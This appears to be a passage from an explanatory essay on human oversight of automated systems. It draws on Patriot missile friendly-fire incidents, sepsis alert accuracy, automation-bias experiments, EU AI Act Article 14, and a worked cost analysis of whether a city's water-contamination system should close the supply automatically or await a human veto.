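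The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In the water example, delay does harm from the first minute, but a missile crew loses little by waiting as long as it can still fire in time, and it gets more evidence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A review of the crew's compliance would therefore not have found the problem.

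In a second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against real missiles, and the other two (18%) were mistakenly against friendly aircraft.

The two mistakes were still extremely rare, at about one per 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights. But friendly flights outnumbered missile engagements by more than 4,000 to 1, so the two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of the engagements. Testing the system only against missiles could not have revealed this.

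The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended more operator control. Hawley says that earlier tests had exposed the misclassification problem, but operators' training didn't include this information. He warns against blaming the operators too much, because designers, trainers and commanders had made the underlying decisions years earlier. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing also said that past exercises had shown identification to be too unreliable, and recommended operating Patriot manually.

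Manual control isn't always safer than automated control. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

### Alerts that are usually wrong

Patriot crews rarely had to fire, whereas hospital staff may get alerts all day. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, or 18%, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of those 6,971. It missed another 1,709 cases, about two thirds of the total.

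Each alert meant about a 12% chance of sepsis. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, that is well above the threshold for examining the patient. But a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time, which makes it easy to see why staff might stop paying attention. The data are several years old, so they don't show how accurate such alerts are now.

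The city would have a milder form of this problem. At the threshold of 1/21, it would close the supply on about 74% of contaminated mornings instead of 38%. If the network is right, the city would close the supply about once a year, and three in four of those closures would be needless. If the sensors in each cabinet have an unnoticed correlation of 0.1, it would close the supply seven or eight times a year, and only about one in 30 of those closures would be justified.

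### How people use advice under time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Kahn and colleagues tested it in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, who had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for a similar group of young civilians tested in 2022. Both percentages include trials where the advice was correct. A statistical model predicted that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians would follow incorrect advice.

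Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the civilians identified 52%, little better than guessing. The statistical model adjusted for the gap in accuracy, but it couldn't adjust for the three years between the two tests.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The 45% is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is about as many as all the easier trials in which they got AI advice, so they seem to include trials where the advice confirmed the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept a correct answer in those trials shouldn't be counted as rejecting the advice.

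In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a task closer to their daily work. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The main question was whether the percentage was above or below 25, a cutoff that matters for genetic testing.

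In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI system's answer, which was on the wrong side of the limit. In another 29, correct AI advice led an expert to fix a mistake. The experts' percentages still became more accurate on average, so an AI system can improve the typical estimate while causing more wrong decisions than it prevents.

Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common. There were 19 in each condition, but the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain. Across all the images, the experts also gave the AI system's estimate more weight when they were short of time.

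*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online workers judged something they had no stake in. A tired engineer at a water utility probably falls between these two groups.

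The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work. If the reviewer can close the supply with one click but must write a justification to keep it open, the city should expect the reviewer to close it. The city would do better to make both choices equally easy and have the reviewer write down the simple second estimate before seeing the 0.96.

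### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse the output or stop the system. The article doesn't require them to check every step or specify how much time they must have.

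Annex III of the Act lists safety components in water supply among its high-risk uses, so the rules could well apply to the invented city if it were in the EU. They would not apply to Patriot, because the Act excludes military systems.

Article 14 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

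### Acting automatically or waiting for a person

The best argument for letting the city's system act without waiting is the harm caused by delay. If a person needs ten minutes to confirm a closure at a posterior of 0.96, the expected loss from waiting is 0.32 units, eight times the expected loss of 0.04 from a needless shut-off.

The city could set limits in advance on when the system closes the supply automatically. Requiring at least 202 alarms would ensure that closure is justified even if both assumptions are wrong, but it would make the system almost useless, because at most about 3% of contaminated mornings would reach that number.

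Limiting what the system can do seems better. It could close the supply for one hour at 175 alarms, after which a person would have to decide whether to keep it closed. If the harm from a shut-off builds up evenly over time, a needless closure then does 0.1 units of harm and a justified one prevents 2 units. The system could also hand over to a person if it closes the supply twice in a month, or if anyone has changed the sensors since the last review.

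A person who hasn't checked the 300 readings may still have good reason to overrule the system. An engineer who knows that a faulty update went out at 2 a.m. can explain the alarms with that one fact, which isn't in the network. The Patriot crew could also have used the position of friendly aircraft without understanding the classification software.

Whether a veto helps on average depends on how well people use it. Suppose a person vetoes a fraction a of needless closures and a fraction b of justified ones. The first kind of veto saves 1 unit and the second costs 20, so the veto reduces the expected cost only if

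a / b > 20 × odds of contamination

At this morning's odds of 24 to 1, the person would have to be almost 500 times as likely to veto a needless closure as a justified one. Only a fact as decisive as the faulty update could justify that, not a general feeling that the number looks too high. Across all the mornings when the network recommends closure, the required ratio is only about 6, because most of those mornings are less clear-cut.

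If the cabinets have the unnoticed correlation, the ratio falls to about 0.7. So few closures would then be justified that even a person who vetoed them at random would save the city money. The case for a veto is therefore strongest when nobody has tested the network against real outcomes, and weakens as the evidence for the network improves. In either case, the person should let the system close the supply before deciding whether to veto, because an hour of deliberation then costs at most 0.1 units instead of 1.9.
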